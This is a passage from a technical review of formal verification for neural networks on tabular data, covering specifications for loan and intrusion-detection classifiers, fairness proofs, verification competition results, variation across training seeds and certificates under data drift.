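and its minimum is −0.4. Under the rule, income − debt − 0.9 is never negative, so the verifier may subtract β times this quantity from the bound. With β = 1 the bound becomes 0.36 − 0.6 × debt. Debt is at most 0.1 in the box, so the margin is at least 0.3.

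The lender doesn't have to write every rule by hand. Sheatsley and colleagues learn rules from data with an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that some record breaks. Take two yes-or-no features, "uses TCP" and "has a flag set", and four candidate rules:

- the record uses TCP or has a flag
- the record uses TCP or has no flag
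- the record doesn't use TCP or has a flag
- the record doesn't use TCP or has no flag

A TCP record with a flag breaks the last rule, a TCP record without one breaks the third, and a non-TCP record without one breaks the first. That leaves only the second rule, which is equivalent to saying that flags occur only with TCP.

Learned rules are riskier for proofs than for attacks. If the lender leaves out a true rule, the region is too large and the verifier fails to certify some cases it otherwise could. But a false rule makes the region too small, so the certificate doesn't cover some real applicants, and nothing warns the lender of the gap. A rule that every past record obeys may still be false for the next one. Sheatsley and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the strictest rules amount to memorising the training data, while looser rules can fit new records.

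Changing a dataset's columns can be easier than writing rules for them. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) avoided features that depend strongly on one another, such as the mean size of forward packets and the deviation in total packet size. Their specification language could express only simple arithmetic, so they gave the network the sizes, timing, flags and directions of individual packets instead.

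### What an attacker can change

The region also depends on who might change the record. A loan applicant can round up an income but can't easily alter a repayment history held by someone else. In network traffic, attackers control the packets they send but not the replies.

Flood and colleagues built this into a test of a network that detects SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. The network took the first 26 packets of each connection as input, about 12 of which came from the attacker. An attacker could delay those packets, pad them or switch on harmless TCP flags. These changes only raise a feature's value, so the specification used each feature's current value as its lower limit and fixed everything the attacker didn't control. This requires separate lower and upper limits, because a symmetric radius would also allow values to fall.

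The researchers raised the upper limits on randomly chosen sets of up to 16 features step by step until the verifier found counterexamples. These began to appear when the features could rise by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. Delaying packets was by far the most effective way to evade detection. Padding needed much larger changes, and switching on flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per connection on a laptop. The ranking holds only for this one network, but the operator can use it to decide which weakness to fix first, which a single certified radius would not show.

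### Comparing two applicants

Fairness requirements often concern two records. Individual fairness, as most verification papers define it, requires that two similar people get the same answer even if they differ in a protected attribute such as sex or race. A local robustness specification can't express this requirement because it compares inputs to one fixed data point, and here both people can vary.

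Khedr and Shoukry turn it into an ordinary verification problem by running two copies of the network side by side. Each weight matrix becomes a larger matrix that contains the original twice, once for each copy, with zeros elsewhere. The first copy reads record x, the second reads x′, and an extra output is positive if their classes differ. Two records count as similar if

|xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ δⱼ for every feature j

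The lender sets δⱼ to the full range for the protected attribute, to 0 for columns that must match, and to a small value for columns that may differ slightly.

This condition links the two records, so it doesn't describe a box, but a change of variables turns it into one. The combined network can take x and a vector of differences d as its inputs and compute x′ = x + d in its first layer. Each dⱼ then runs from −δⱼ to δⱼ independently of x. Any verifier that accepts boxes, including alpha-beta-CROWN, could take the problem in this form. It would still be harder to verify than local robustness, because the combined network has twice as many neurons and x ranges over the whole table instead of a small neighbourhood, which makes more neurons unstable.

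If the property allows small numeric differences, a network can satisfy it over the whole table only if, for each combination of categories, those numeric columns never change the class, which most lenders would not want. Suppose a network refuses an applicant with an income of 20,000 and approves an otherwise identical one with 60,000, and the lender treats incomes within 1,000 of each other as similar. If income rises from 20,000 to 60,000 in steps of 1,000, the answer must change at some step, and the two applicants on either side of that step are similar but get different answers.

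In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the change in the predicted probability instead of forbidding a change of class. A network can then respond to income, but only gradually. However, the verifier can no longer ignore the final sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. They therefore enclose the sigmoid between piecewise linear functions and solve the whole problem with mixed integer programming.

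Benussi and colleagues also measure similarity in a way that accounts for correlations between columns. One measure they use is the Mahalanobis distance, under which a change is small if the data often vary in that direction. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.8, both can rise together by about 0.95 standard deviations before the distance reaches 1. If one rises while the other falls, each can change by only about 0.32 standard deviations. The resulting region is a tilted ellipse. They enclose it in a tilted rectangle because linear inequalities can describe a rectangle, and a proof for the rectangle also holds for the ellipse inside it.

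### VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 2.0 supports the linear constraints that its predecessor lacked. It can also express nonlinear relations, refer to several networks and apply one network to several inputs. A lender could specify two applicants whose incomes differ by no more than a given amount, and require that the same network not approve one and refuse the other. The new version also has a formal grammar and strict types. Ladner and colleagues report that tools accepted slightly different syntax because the old format had no standard parser.

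| Problem with a uniform box | Remedy | How to give it to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Columns have different units | A radius for each column | Separate lower and upper limits |
| Points between categories | One problem per category | Fixed one-hot inputs, several runs |
| Impossible combinations | Rules between columns | Linear constraints in VNN-LIB 2.0, or extra outputs |
| Features nobody can change | One-sided or zero ranges | Separate lower and upper limits |
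| Requirements about two people | Two copies of the network | A combined network, or VNN-LIB 2.0 |

Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 competition's extended track exist only in the new format. The names of two of them, "monotonic" and "isomorphic" ACAS Xu, suggest they compare inputs or networks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and alpha-beta-CROWN won with the maximum total, so no other tool beat it on any of the six. The verifier can evidently handle at least some specifications beyond boxes, though none of these benchmarks is known to use tabular records.

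### Evidence from intrusion detection

Flood and colleagues ran the most detailed test of hand-written tabular specifications. They used Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex, and wrote the properties in the Vehicle language. Their main network had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons and about 44,000 parameters.

The properties were global. One simple property covered nmap, a program that scans networks for open ports. If very little time has passed since the last connection between the same two addresses, and the first three packets are close in size to those of a standard scan, the neural network must classify the traffic as malicious. Properties for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server with requests, also described valid connections and the normal gaps between packets.

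Some properties required too much computation to check in full. Each of ten packets can travel in either direction, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own check. The researchers kept only four common patterns of directions, which covered about 60% of the malicious training data and cut the number of checks to 16. The proof therefore doesn't cover traffic with any other pattern. Verifying all the global specifications for a network of this size took about eight minutes.

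An ordinarily trained network satisfied none of the nmap properties, even after the researchers narrowed the ranges. They therefore searched the specified regions for inputs that it misclassified, added them to the training data and retrained the network. The training traffic came from a public collection recorded in 2017. One test set came from a similar collection recorded in 2018, and the other contained attacks that the researchers generated under different network conditions. The table gives F1 scores for denial-of-service attacks, which combine the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

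| Network | 2018 collection | Generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID, an established detector | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Same network, trained on the specifications | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The retrained network also scored 0.89 on attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a remote login service, although its training data contained no attacks of this type. Without the specifications, the network scored 0.45.

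Flood and colleagues also trained a network for ordinary local robustness with a radius of 0.1 and verified that it was robust around each input point. It scored only 0.58 on traffic from another dataset, hardly better than a network with ordinary training. This is the closest to a direct comparison between a uniform box and a specification written for the columns, and the network trained with the uniform box did clearly worse.

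The large gain in this comparison came from the extra training data, since the proof did not change the network. The specifications also contained information that the original data did not, because an expert had written down that rapid repeated connections are suspicious, a pattern that floods and password guessing share. The experiment shows that expert knowledge about columns can improve a classifier and that a verifier can confirm what the classifier learned, but it doesn't show that a local certificate is wrong about the small changes it covers.

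### Evidence from fairness proofs

Four projects have proved fairness properties for networks trained on standard tables, and none of them used alpha-beta-CROWN for the proofs.

Biswas and Rajan used Z3, a general solver for logical formulas. They divided the table into smaller regions and, for each region, removed the neurons that are always inactive there, which left a much smaller network to check. They tested this on 25 networks from four sources, including models that users published on the data science site Kaggle. Z3 alone couldn't settle the fairness property in days, but with these steps most queries finished within an hour. If time runs short, their tool also removes neurons that appear inactive in simulations. The proof then applies to the reduced network, so a lender would have to deploy that network to benefit from the proof.

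Khedr and Shoukry used PeregriNN, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. They mention alpha-CROWN only as one way of computing bounds during training. They check each combination of categories separately and report the share of combinations without any unfair pair. Their networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, or 30 for German Credit. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the training had a large effect:

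| Records may differ in | Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Combinations proved fair, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute only | Adult | 84.6%, 82.3% | 1.8%, 97.9% |
| Protected attribute only | German Credit | 75.3%, 72.7% | 14.8%, 92.6% |
| Also numeric columns, slightly | Adult | 84.6%, 82.3% | 6.4%, 100% |
| Also numeric columns, slightly | German Credit | 75.3%, 73.0% | 8.6%, 95.1% |

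These are shares of category combinations, not of people, so a combination that describes nobody in the data counts as much as one that describes thousands. The 100% for Adult also needs care because of the argument about small steps in income. If the numeric columns could vary over their full ranges, the network's decisions for a given combination of categories would not depend on those columns at all, and its 82.3% accuracy would come from the categories alone.

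Khedr and Shoukry also compared local and global proofs on Adult. For one network, with a similarity limit of 0.03, the verifier found no unfair pair near the training records, so local fairness was 100%. Over the whole table, only 66% of the combinations were fair. For another network, with a limit of 0.07, the figures were 100% and 57%. Checks around known records can therefore miss a lot of unfairness elsewhere, though some of it may concern people who don't exist.

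Benussi and colleagues used mixed integer programming on Adult, German Credit, a table on payment defaults and a table on violent crime. Their networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and the solver had up to 180 seconds per problem. Leaving the protected columns out of training did not guarantee fairness. For every network, once the distance between two people could reach 0.25, the bound on the difference in probability was above 0.5, enough to put them in different classes. Other columns can evidently act as proxies for the missing ones. Using the solver during training reduced the bounds by orders of magnitude, but took about three hours per network on average.

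In *FairNNV*, Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) used NNV, a MATLAB tool that computes the exact set of possible outputs, to check three networks each for Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing (a table of a Portuguese bank's customers). They tested each network on 100 random records. When only the protected attribute changed, they verified 87% to 89% of the Adult records, 74% to 77% of the German Credit records and 84% to 89% of the Bank Marketing records as fair. All 100 checks took less than a second, which is unsurprising because the region is a single point when one yes-or-no attribute changes and everything else is fixed. Running the network once more would give the same answer.

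The verifier becomes useful when the numeric columns can also vary. As Tumlin and colleagues raised the limit from 0.02 to 0.1, the verified share fell, most steeply for Adult. When they retrained the three Adult networks with a common method for reducing bias, the usual statistical measures of fairness improved for all of them. But the verified shares generally fell, so a lender who looked only at the statistical measures would usually have chosen a network with fewer guarantees.

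Tumlin and colleagues preferred NNV because they thought alpha-beta-CROWN approximates the network and can't give complete guarantees. That is true when it uses only linear bounds, but with branch-and-bound it is complete for ReLU networks like theirs, which have at most 202 neurons, so there is no obvious reason it couldn't do the same work.

### Why a plain box may still be worth checking

Supporters of uniform boxes can reply that a good specification takes far more work. Flood and colleagues rewrote some of theirs more than 40 times. Typically the verifier found a counterexample that no real traffic could produce, such as a connection with a negative duration, and a person had to recognise this and add a rule. Each round took about 30 seconds of computing, so the human effort was the larger burden. Mistakes are also easy to make. The published formula for one flooding attack ends by requiring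 the answer "benign", presumably a misprint for "malicious", and a verifier would check the formula as written.

Even a careful specification leaves many records uncovered. The properties that Flood and colleagues verified for denial-of-service attacks covered 83% of the malicious connections in the test data, but those for harmless traffic covered only 2% of the harmless connections. The researchers think it is impossible to describe malicious traffic completely. A box needs no such description and is available for every record.

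Once written, however, a global specification can be used to verify many networks. Flood and colleagues trained seven larger networks with the same regions and verified a property of normal web traffic on all of them without changing it. Verification took 41 seconds for the original network and about five and a half hours for the largest, which had 2.8 million parameters.

A proof over a box is valid even if the box contains impossible records. If the margin is positive everywhere in the box, it is positive for every real record in it. At worst, the impossible records prevent the lender from getting a certificate. This makes a box a sensible first check. If the verifier proves it, the lender needs no rules about that region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, somebody has to ask whether it could be a real applicant, and more work is needed only if it could not.

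But the reply covers only the records inside the box, not an owner who becomes a renter or an applicant whose income and debt both rise by a full standard deviation. Enlarging the box to include these changes also adds many more impossible points, and soon the verifier will prove very little. Robustness within a small box is best seen as a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer when an income rises by a few dollars probably has a fault, but passing this test is weak evidence of how it handles the larger changes that applicants experience.

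### Restricting a proof to likely records

Another way to exclude impossible records is to learn from data what real ones look like. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, trains a second network, called a flow, that converts simple random numbers into realistic inputs and can also run in reverse. The flow is designed so that the most likely inputs correspond to a region that linear constraints can describe. A verifier can then join the flow to the classifier and check only inputs that are likely under the flow. For a lender, the flow could replace dozens of hand-written rules.

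The method is not yet ready for that use. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested it only on images, and their verification experiment used handwritten zeros. A single proof over many possible zeros took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 160 separate local proofs with alpha-beta-CROWN. But the verifier, Marabou, behaved erratically with several networks at once, so the region it checked contained less than 1% of the intended one. They didn't use alpha-beta-CROWN for the single proof because it did not support that kind of specification, though that may have changed since the competition adopted VNN-LIB 2.0.

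The quality of the proof also depends on the flow. In their tests, the learned region appeared to contain the real digits but probably some unrealistic images too, so the result is pessimistic but not wrong. A flow that left out real inputs would do more harm. This is a serious concern for tabular data, because unusual applicants are by definition unlikely, and they may be the people for whom a lender most needs to know how the classifier behaves.

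## Whether results on images predict results on tabular networks

A lender might hope that several kinds of result on images also hold for tabular data: the verifier gives no wrong answers, finishes in reasonable time, certifies a large share of inputs, and certifies more of them under one training method than another. The evidence that these results carry over is uneven. Verification is probably at least as fast on tabular networks. The share of images certified hardly predicts the share of records certified, and findings about training can change from one image dataset to the next.

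### Why few inputs should help

A linear bound subtracts one term per input from the margin, so it subtracts few terms when there are few inputs. If every coefficient is 0.1 and the radius is 0.1, it subtracts 7.84 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 0.14 for the 14 features of an Adult record. A margin of 1 would then be enough to certify the record but not the digit.

The same sum limits how far a first-layer neuron's input can move. With the numbers above, a neuron whose input is 0.5 before any perturbation is unstable for the digit but stable for the table row.

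This comparison overstates the advantage of tables, though, because the coefficients are unlikely to be the same size. Training software usually starts a layer's weights at a typical size proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that each neuron's input has a similar spread whatever n is. With this scaling, coefficients of 0.1 for 784 inputs correspond to about 0.75 for 14. The drop for the table is then about 1.05, and its advantage shrinks from a factor of 56 to about 7.5. A lender can cancel the remaining advantage by choosing a radius of 0.75. For the income column, with a standard deviation of 15,000, that is a change of 11,250, which is large but not absurd.

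### Why a small network can still be hard

Verification can take very long in the worst case, including for shallow networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given output, known as reachability, is NP-complete "even for the simplest neural networks".

The SAT ReLU benchmark from the 2026 competition shows how a single hidden layer can hold a hard problem. Each network encodes a logical formula made of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether any choice of yes and no satisfies all the clauses at once. This is the 3-SAT problem, a standard example of an NP-complete problem. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, one neuron can check the clause above:

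ReLU(c − a − b)

This neuron outputs 1 if c is 1 and both a and b are 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable check that each input is exactly 0 or 1. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses therefore needs 700 neurons in one layer. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

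This argument applies only when many inputs can change at once, since input splitting works well with two or three. The theory is more worrying for a table in which 100 one-hot inputs may change together. Even then, it describes the worst case, and alpha-beta-CROWN and three other tools solved all 100 instances in the SAT ReLU benchmark. But another verifier, NNV, found all 50 counterexamples and completed none of the 50 proofs.

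LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on the stability of a flying robot's controller, is a starker case. Ladner and colleagues list it with six inputs and 275 parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, each settled all 80 instances, proving 68 of them, and no other tool proved any. Some of the others may have failed because they did not support the specification, so the results don't measure difficulty alone. Still, a user who picked a verifier at random for this network would probably have got no proofs.

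### Solved shares in the 2026 competition

The competition's results for individual benchmarks allow a rougher but broader comparison. The entrant SuperSimple is useful here because it doesn't use branch-and-bound. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline to show what a non-expert can achieve with simple techniques and modest hardware. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them gives an answer. The table compares it with alpha-beta-CROWN, with the low-dimensional benchmarks first.

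| Benchmark | Inputs | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled by SuperSimple | Proofs (alpha-beta-CROWN, SuperSimple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100% | 49.5% | 139, 54 |
| cersyve (control) | 2 to 6 | 100% | 50.0% | 6, 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 100% | 76.2% | 418, 161 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 100% | 65.0% | 50, 31 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 121, 120 |
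| CORA (fully connected, images) | 784 or 3,072 | 84.4% | 81.7% | 25, 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 80.0% | 16.5% | 127, 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 88.5% | 17.5% | 139, 0 |
| ViT (transformers, images) | 3,072 | 61.5% | 0% | 123, 0 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,378 instances in the first four benchmarks, and 460 of the 600 in CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT. We would expect this if having few inputs made verification easier. It was also fast on ACAS Xu, typically taking about two seconds for a proof and less than half a second for a counterexample, excluding start-up, in the first few dozen runs that Ladner and colleagues list.

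SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples in safeNLP, but it proved only 246 (40%) of the 613 specifications that alpha-beta-CROWN proved in the first four benchmarks. Linear bounds were often too loose even with few inputs, but having few inputs made it possible for branch-and-bound to prove the remaining specifications. A lender who runs only CROWN because the network is small may therefore get many "unknown" results that the full verifier would resolve in seconds.

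SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 provable specifications for MalBeWare, whose networks have about 4,000 inputs, but only 54 of 139 for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five. The size of the input region and the way the network was trained probably matter more than the number of inputs. ACAS Xu specifications cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, as specifications for tabular data often would.

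The gap between the small benchmarks and the image benchmarks is partly due to how the images were selected. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers made CIFAR-100 more challenging by removing the images that plain CROWN could verify, and they filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. For ViT, they removed both the easy proofs and the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. This selection largely explains SuperSimple's zeros in the last three rows. The safeNLP team, by contrast, drew its specifications at random, so the table doesn't show that a typical image is 20 points harder to settle than a typical sentence.

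A less selective figure comes from Kaulen's tests of six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. He gave alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, and 2,994 of them (5%) timed out. Over 23,000 of the queries were trivial because the network misclassified the image, and a misclassified image can't count as robust. About 8% of the queries on correctly classified images timed out. The timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of computing. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training.

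He then built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by taking ten of these queries per network. Two had taken under 10 seconds, two had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three had taken longer, and three had timed out. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries, and SuperSimple settled 11, all by finding counterexamples. These results are for convolutional networks with thousands of inputs, so they give little reason to expect timeouts on a lender's network with two hidden layers.

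### Choosing a verifier from its image results

The tools that did best on images also did best on the small networks, so a high rank on images is a reasonable basis for choosing a tool. A low rank is less informative. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, settled 98.9% of ACAS Xu and 99% of SAT ReLU but nothing in CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Someone choosing by image results would reject CORA, though it may work well on a table with few columns.

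A lack of incorrect results on images is weak evidence that a verifier is sound on tabular networks, even though soundness should carry over more easily than other properties because the rules for bounding a neuron are the same whatever the inputs mean. NeuralSAT had no incorrect results on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or ViT, but the organisers counted 86 incorrect results or missing counterexamples on safeNLP, whose networks are the closest in shape to a tabular classifier. Image benchmarks are also bad at exposing false proofs when most instances with counterexamples have been filtered out. The ViT benchmark's proposers removed most such instances and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and nobody produced a counterexample to any of them.

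### Certified shares

Certified accuracy on images barely predicts certified accuracy on tabular data, because the radius has a different meaning and the baseline score is different. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. In Adult, about 76% of people are in the lower income class, so always predicting that class gives a certified accuracy of about 76% at every radius. A certified accuracy of 70% would therefore be excellent on CIFAR-10 but worse than a constant prediction on Adult.

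Testing robustness at a single radius also has limits within one dataset. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that an expert must know the acceptable radius beforehand and that the result doesn't show how much change each input tolerates. Two networks with the same certified accuracy at one radius may differ greatly at a slightly larger one. The paper proposes finding the largest provable radius for every input and studying the distribution of these radii.

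Their search runs several queries at once. Suppose it starts with radii of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075. If the verifier proves the record robust at 0.05, the program stops the redundant query at 0.025. If the verifier also finds a counterexample at 0.075, the true radius lies between 0.05 and 0.075, and the program divides that interval in the same way. Timeouts leave a wider interval, so the result is a lower bound on the true radius.

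Bosman and colleagues did this for 12 fully connected MNIST networks used in other verification studies. For 11 of them, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution in a statistical test, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. The median radius and the standard deviation of the logarithms then determine the certified share at every radius. For instance, if the median is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then 92% of the correctly classified images have a certificate at 0.01, 50% at 0.02 and 8% at 0.04. The radii for training images did not differ significantly from those for test images, which suggests that radii from a sample can be used to estimate radii for new inputs of the same kind.

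If tabular networks followed the same rule, a lender could verify its network on 100 applicants and estimate the results for the rest, but the rule is unreliable even for images. Most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks did not fit it, and the convolutional networks in their study generally didn't either, however they were trained. Verifying some networks for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs took so much computation that the distributions were imprecise.

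There is also reason to expect the radii to be distributed differently on tabular data. For a linear classifier with two classes, the largest provable radius is the margin at the record divided by the sum of the absolute coefficients. A log-normal distribution has almost no values close to zero, which suits handwritten digits because few of them lie near the border between two classes, but loan applicants often lie near it. If their scores form a bell curve around the approval threshold, many radii will be close to zero and a log-normal curve will fit badly. A few hundred queries on a public table would test this conjecture.

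The method carries over from images to tabular networks much better than the curve does. A lender who can't choose ε in advance can find the largest provable radius for each applicant in a sample, convert it into dollars or years, and see how many decisions depend on implausibly small differences.

### Training methods and random seeds

Researchers often use certified accuracy on images to argue that one way of building or training a network is better than another. Kaulen's six classifiers suggest that such a conclusion can change even between image datasets. Widening the network lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, partly because of timeouts, but raised it slightly on TinyImageNet, from 27.81% to 28.35%. There was only one network of each kind, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

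The accuracy lost by training image networks for certification may not predict the loss on tabular data either. The CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 2/255 classified 83.54% of unmodified images correctly, and the one for 8/255 only 57.19%. Khedr and Shoukry's fairness training lowered accuracy on Adult and German Credit by two or three points, but the losses are hard to compare because fairness is a different requirement and their networks were tiny. The CIFAR-10 network for the larger radius had far fewer timeouts, 134 against 658, whereas Bosman and colleagues found that training against attacks generally made verification slower. How quickly a robust network can be verified seems to depend on how it was trained.

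The choice of verifier can also distort these comparisons. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, studied two MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each trained with a different method for making certificates easier to find. In one experiment, a fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming, which gives a tighter relaxation, certified 22%. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow one alone. An attack showed that at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. The choice of procedure can therefore make the same network look more than twice as robust, and a training method can score higher than another merely because it suits the verifier.

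On a small tabular network where only a few columns can change, a complete verifier can usually prove or disprove the property for every record. The share of records certified then reflects the network rather than the verifier's limits, so comparisons of training methods could be cleaner on German Credit than they have been on CIFAR-10.

Chance in training is a further difficulty. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, differing only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They did the same with NASA images of the Martian surface, where the task is to recognise frost. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 images per network, with up to five minutes per image.

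| Images | Radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compared the spread in certified shares with 11 papers that reported better certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The papers' largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. At the MNIST radius of 0.007, even an average certified share over ten seeds has a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 13 points, so an improvement of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

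The figure of 28.9 points exaggerates the difference between the ten networks because it comes from a steep point on the curve. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008 the mean certified share drops by 59 points, so a shift of 0.001 in a network's typical radius changes its share by about 30 points. The networks therefore differ by only roughly a seventh in the radius they tolerate. Comparing median radii, as the work of Bosman and colleagues allows, would give a less exaggerated and more useful picture.

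The result also comes from ordinary training, and the networks in the other papers compared may have varied less. Le and Cao stopped each run as soon as it reached a set accuracy, so some of their networks may have trained longer than others, which could add to the variation.

Because robustness varies between seeds, a lender could train ten networks and deploy the most robust. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning on the test set. They split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, but for the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311. With only 50 images in each half, chance alone could hide a difference of a few points between networks, so the low correlation may reflect the small test as much as the Mars images. A sensible lender would choose the network using one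 set of applicants and report its certified share on another.

### Direct measurements on tables

Image results matter here because no published study appears to report alpha-beta-CROWN's certified accuracy or running time on Adult, German Credit, a medical table or intrusion records. The fairness proofs for credit and census tables came from other verifiers, and most of these proofs concern pairs of people rather than a box of inputs around one person.

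The nearest match is *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues, 2024). The paper applies interval bound propagation to shallow and deep networks trained on standard intrusion detection data, and reports certified accuracies for perturbations from 0.0001 to 0.9. ReLU and Leaky ReLU made shallow networks more robust, while tanh worked better in deep ones. The study shows that certification methods from image work can be applied to network traffic, but not how alpha-beta-CROWN would compare, because its bounds are generally much tighter than interval bounds.

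The perturbation of 0.9 at the top of that range lets almost any record turn into almost any other if the features run from 0 to 1, as they often do in this field. A classifier with high certified accuracy at that perturbation size would have to give nearly every record the same answer.

The other direct evidence comes from the intrusion detection experiments by Flood and colleagues, in which hand-written specifications were much better for training than a uniform box. An image benchmark could not have predicted this because it has no hand-written specifications to compare with the box. The experiments' running times with Marabou support the expectation that small tabular networks are feasible to verify, and alpha-beta-CROWN on a GPU might well be faster.

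### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would not be especially large. It would train the same fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on four public tables (Adult, German Credit, a medical table and an intrusion detection table), on MNIST, and on a shrunken MNIST in which averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels reduces a digit to 16 numbers. The shrunken digits have about as many inputs as Adult has columns but are still images, so they separate the effect of having few inputs from the effect of using tabular data.

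Each dataset would need three kinds of training: ordinary, against attacks, and with interval bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which searches for settings that do well on several goals at once. Something similar would be needed here, because otherwise a method could do worse only because its settings were poorly chosen. Ten seeds for each combination would give 180 networks.

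For each network, alpha-beta-CROWN would find the largest provable radius for 100 test records, with the one-hot inputs fixed and the numeric columns standardised. Each record would need eight queries, for a total of 144,000 across all the networks. If each query took two seconds, as a typical ACAS Xu proof does, the experiment would take 80 hours on one GPU, though the full-size digits would probably take longer. Rerunning a tenth of the records with a different verifier would catch some of the errors that a single tool might make.

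The most useful result would be how the three training methods rank by median provable radius. If the ranking on the tables matched the one on full-size MNIST, and the gaps were clearly larger than the variation between seeds, a lender could rely on image papers when choosing a training method. If the ranking changed on the tables but not on the shrunken digits, the cause would be something about tabular data itself, and the competition would have a strong reason to add a tabular benchmark. If it changed on both, the number of inputs would be the more likely cause, and low-dimensional benchmarks such as ACAS Xu and safeNLP would be better guides than CIFAR-10.

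## What a certificate is worth on a changing data stream

The evidence so far comes from fixed datasets, but a deployed classifier works on records that keep arriving. The records change, their correct labels change, and the operator retrains the network or updates its preprocessing. Each of these affects a certificate differently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs and "real drift" for a change in the probability of each label for a given input. Either kind can be abrupt, gradual or seasonal.

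### Drift in the inputs

A certificate is a mathematical statement about one box and one set of weights, so a change in who applies for loans can't make it false. If the lender certified the box around an applicant's record in January and has not changed the network since, the network still gives the same answer throughout that box in June. Certified accuracy can become outdated, because it is estimated from a sample of records that may no longer resemble the people now applying.

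The estimate is only approximate even without drift. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin for the average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes. With probability at least 1 − p, the true share is no more than

√(ln(1/p) / 2n)

below the measured one. For 1,000 records and p = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points. A lender who measures a certified accuracy of 80% on 1,000 applicants can therefore be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 76.1%. With 100 applicants the margin is 12.2 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.2.

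To apply this figure to future applicants, the lender has to assume that the records are independent and that their distribution does not change. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) notes that streams often violate both assumptions. Suppose the network's certified accuracy is 85% for salaried applicants and 45% for the self-employed. If the self-employed rise from 10% to 40% of applicants, the overall figure falls from 81% to 69%. That drop is three times the sampling margin, even though the network and its certificates have not changed.

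The margin is too narrow because the records are not independent. On the Electricity stream, Verma and colleagues found that repeating the previous label gives high accuracy, because neighbouring records tend to share a label. If records came in runs of ten near-copies, 1,000 of them would contain about as much information as 100, and a margin of 12 points would be more realistic than 3.9.

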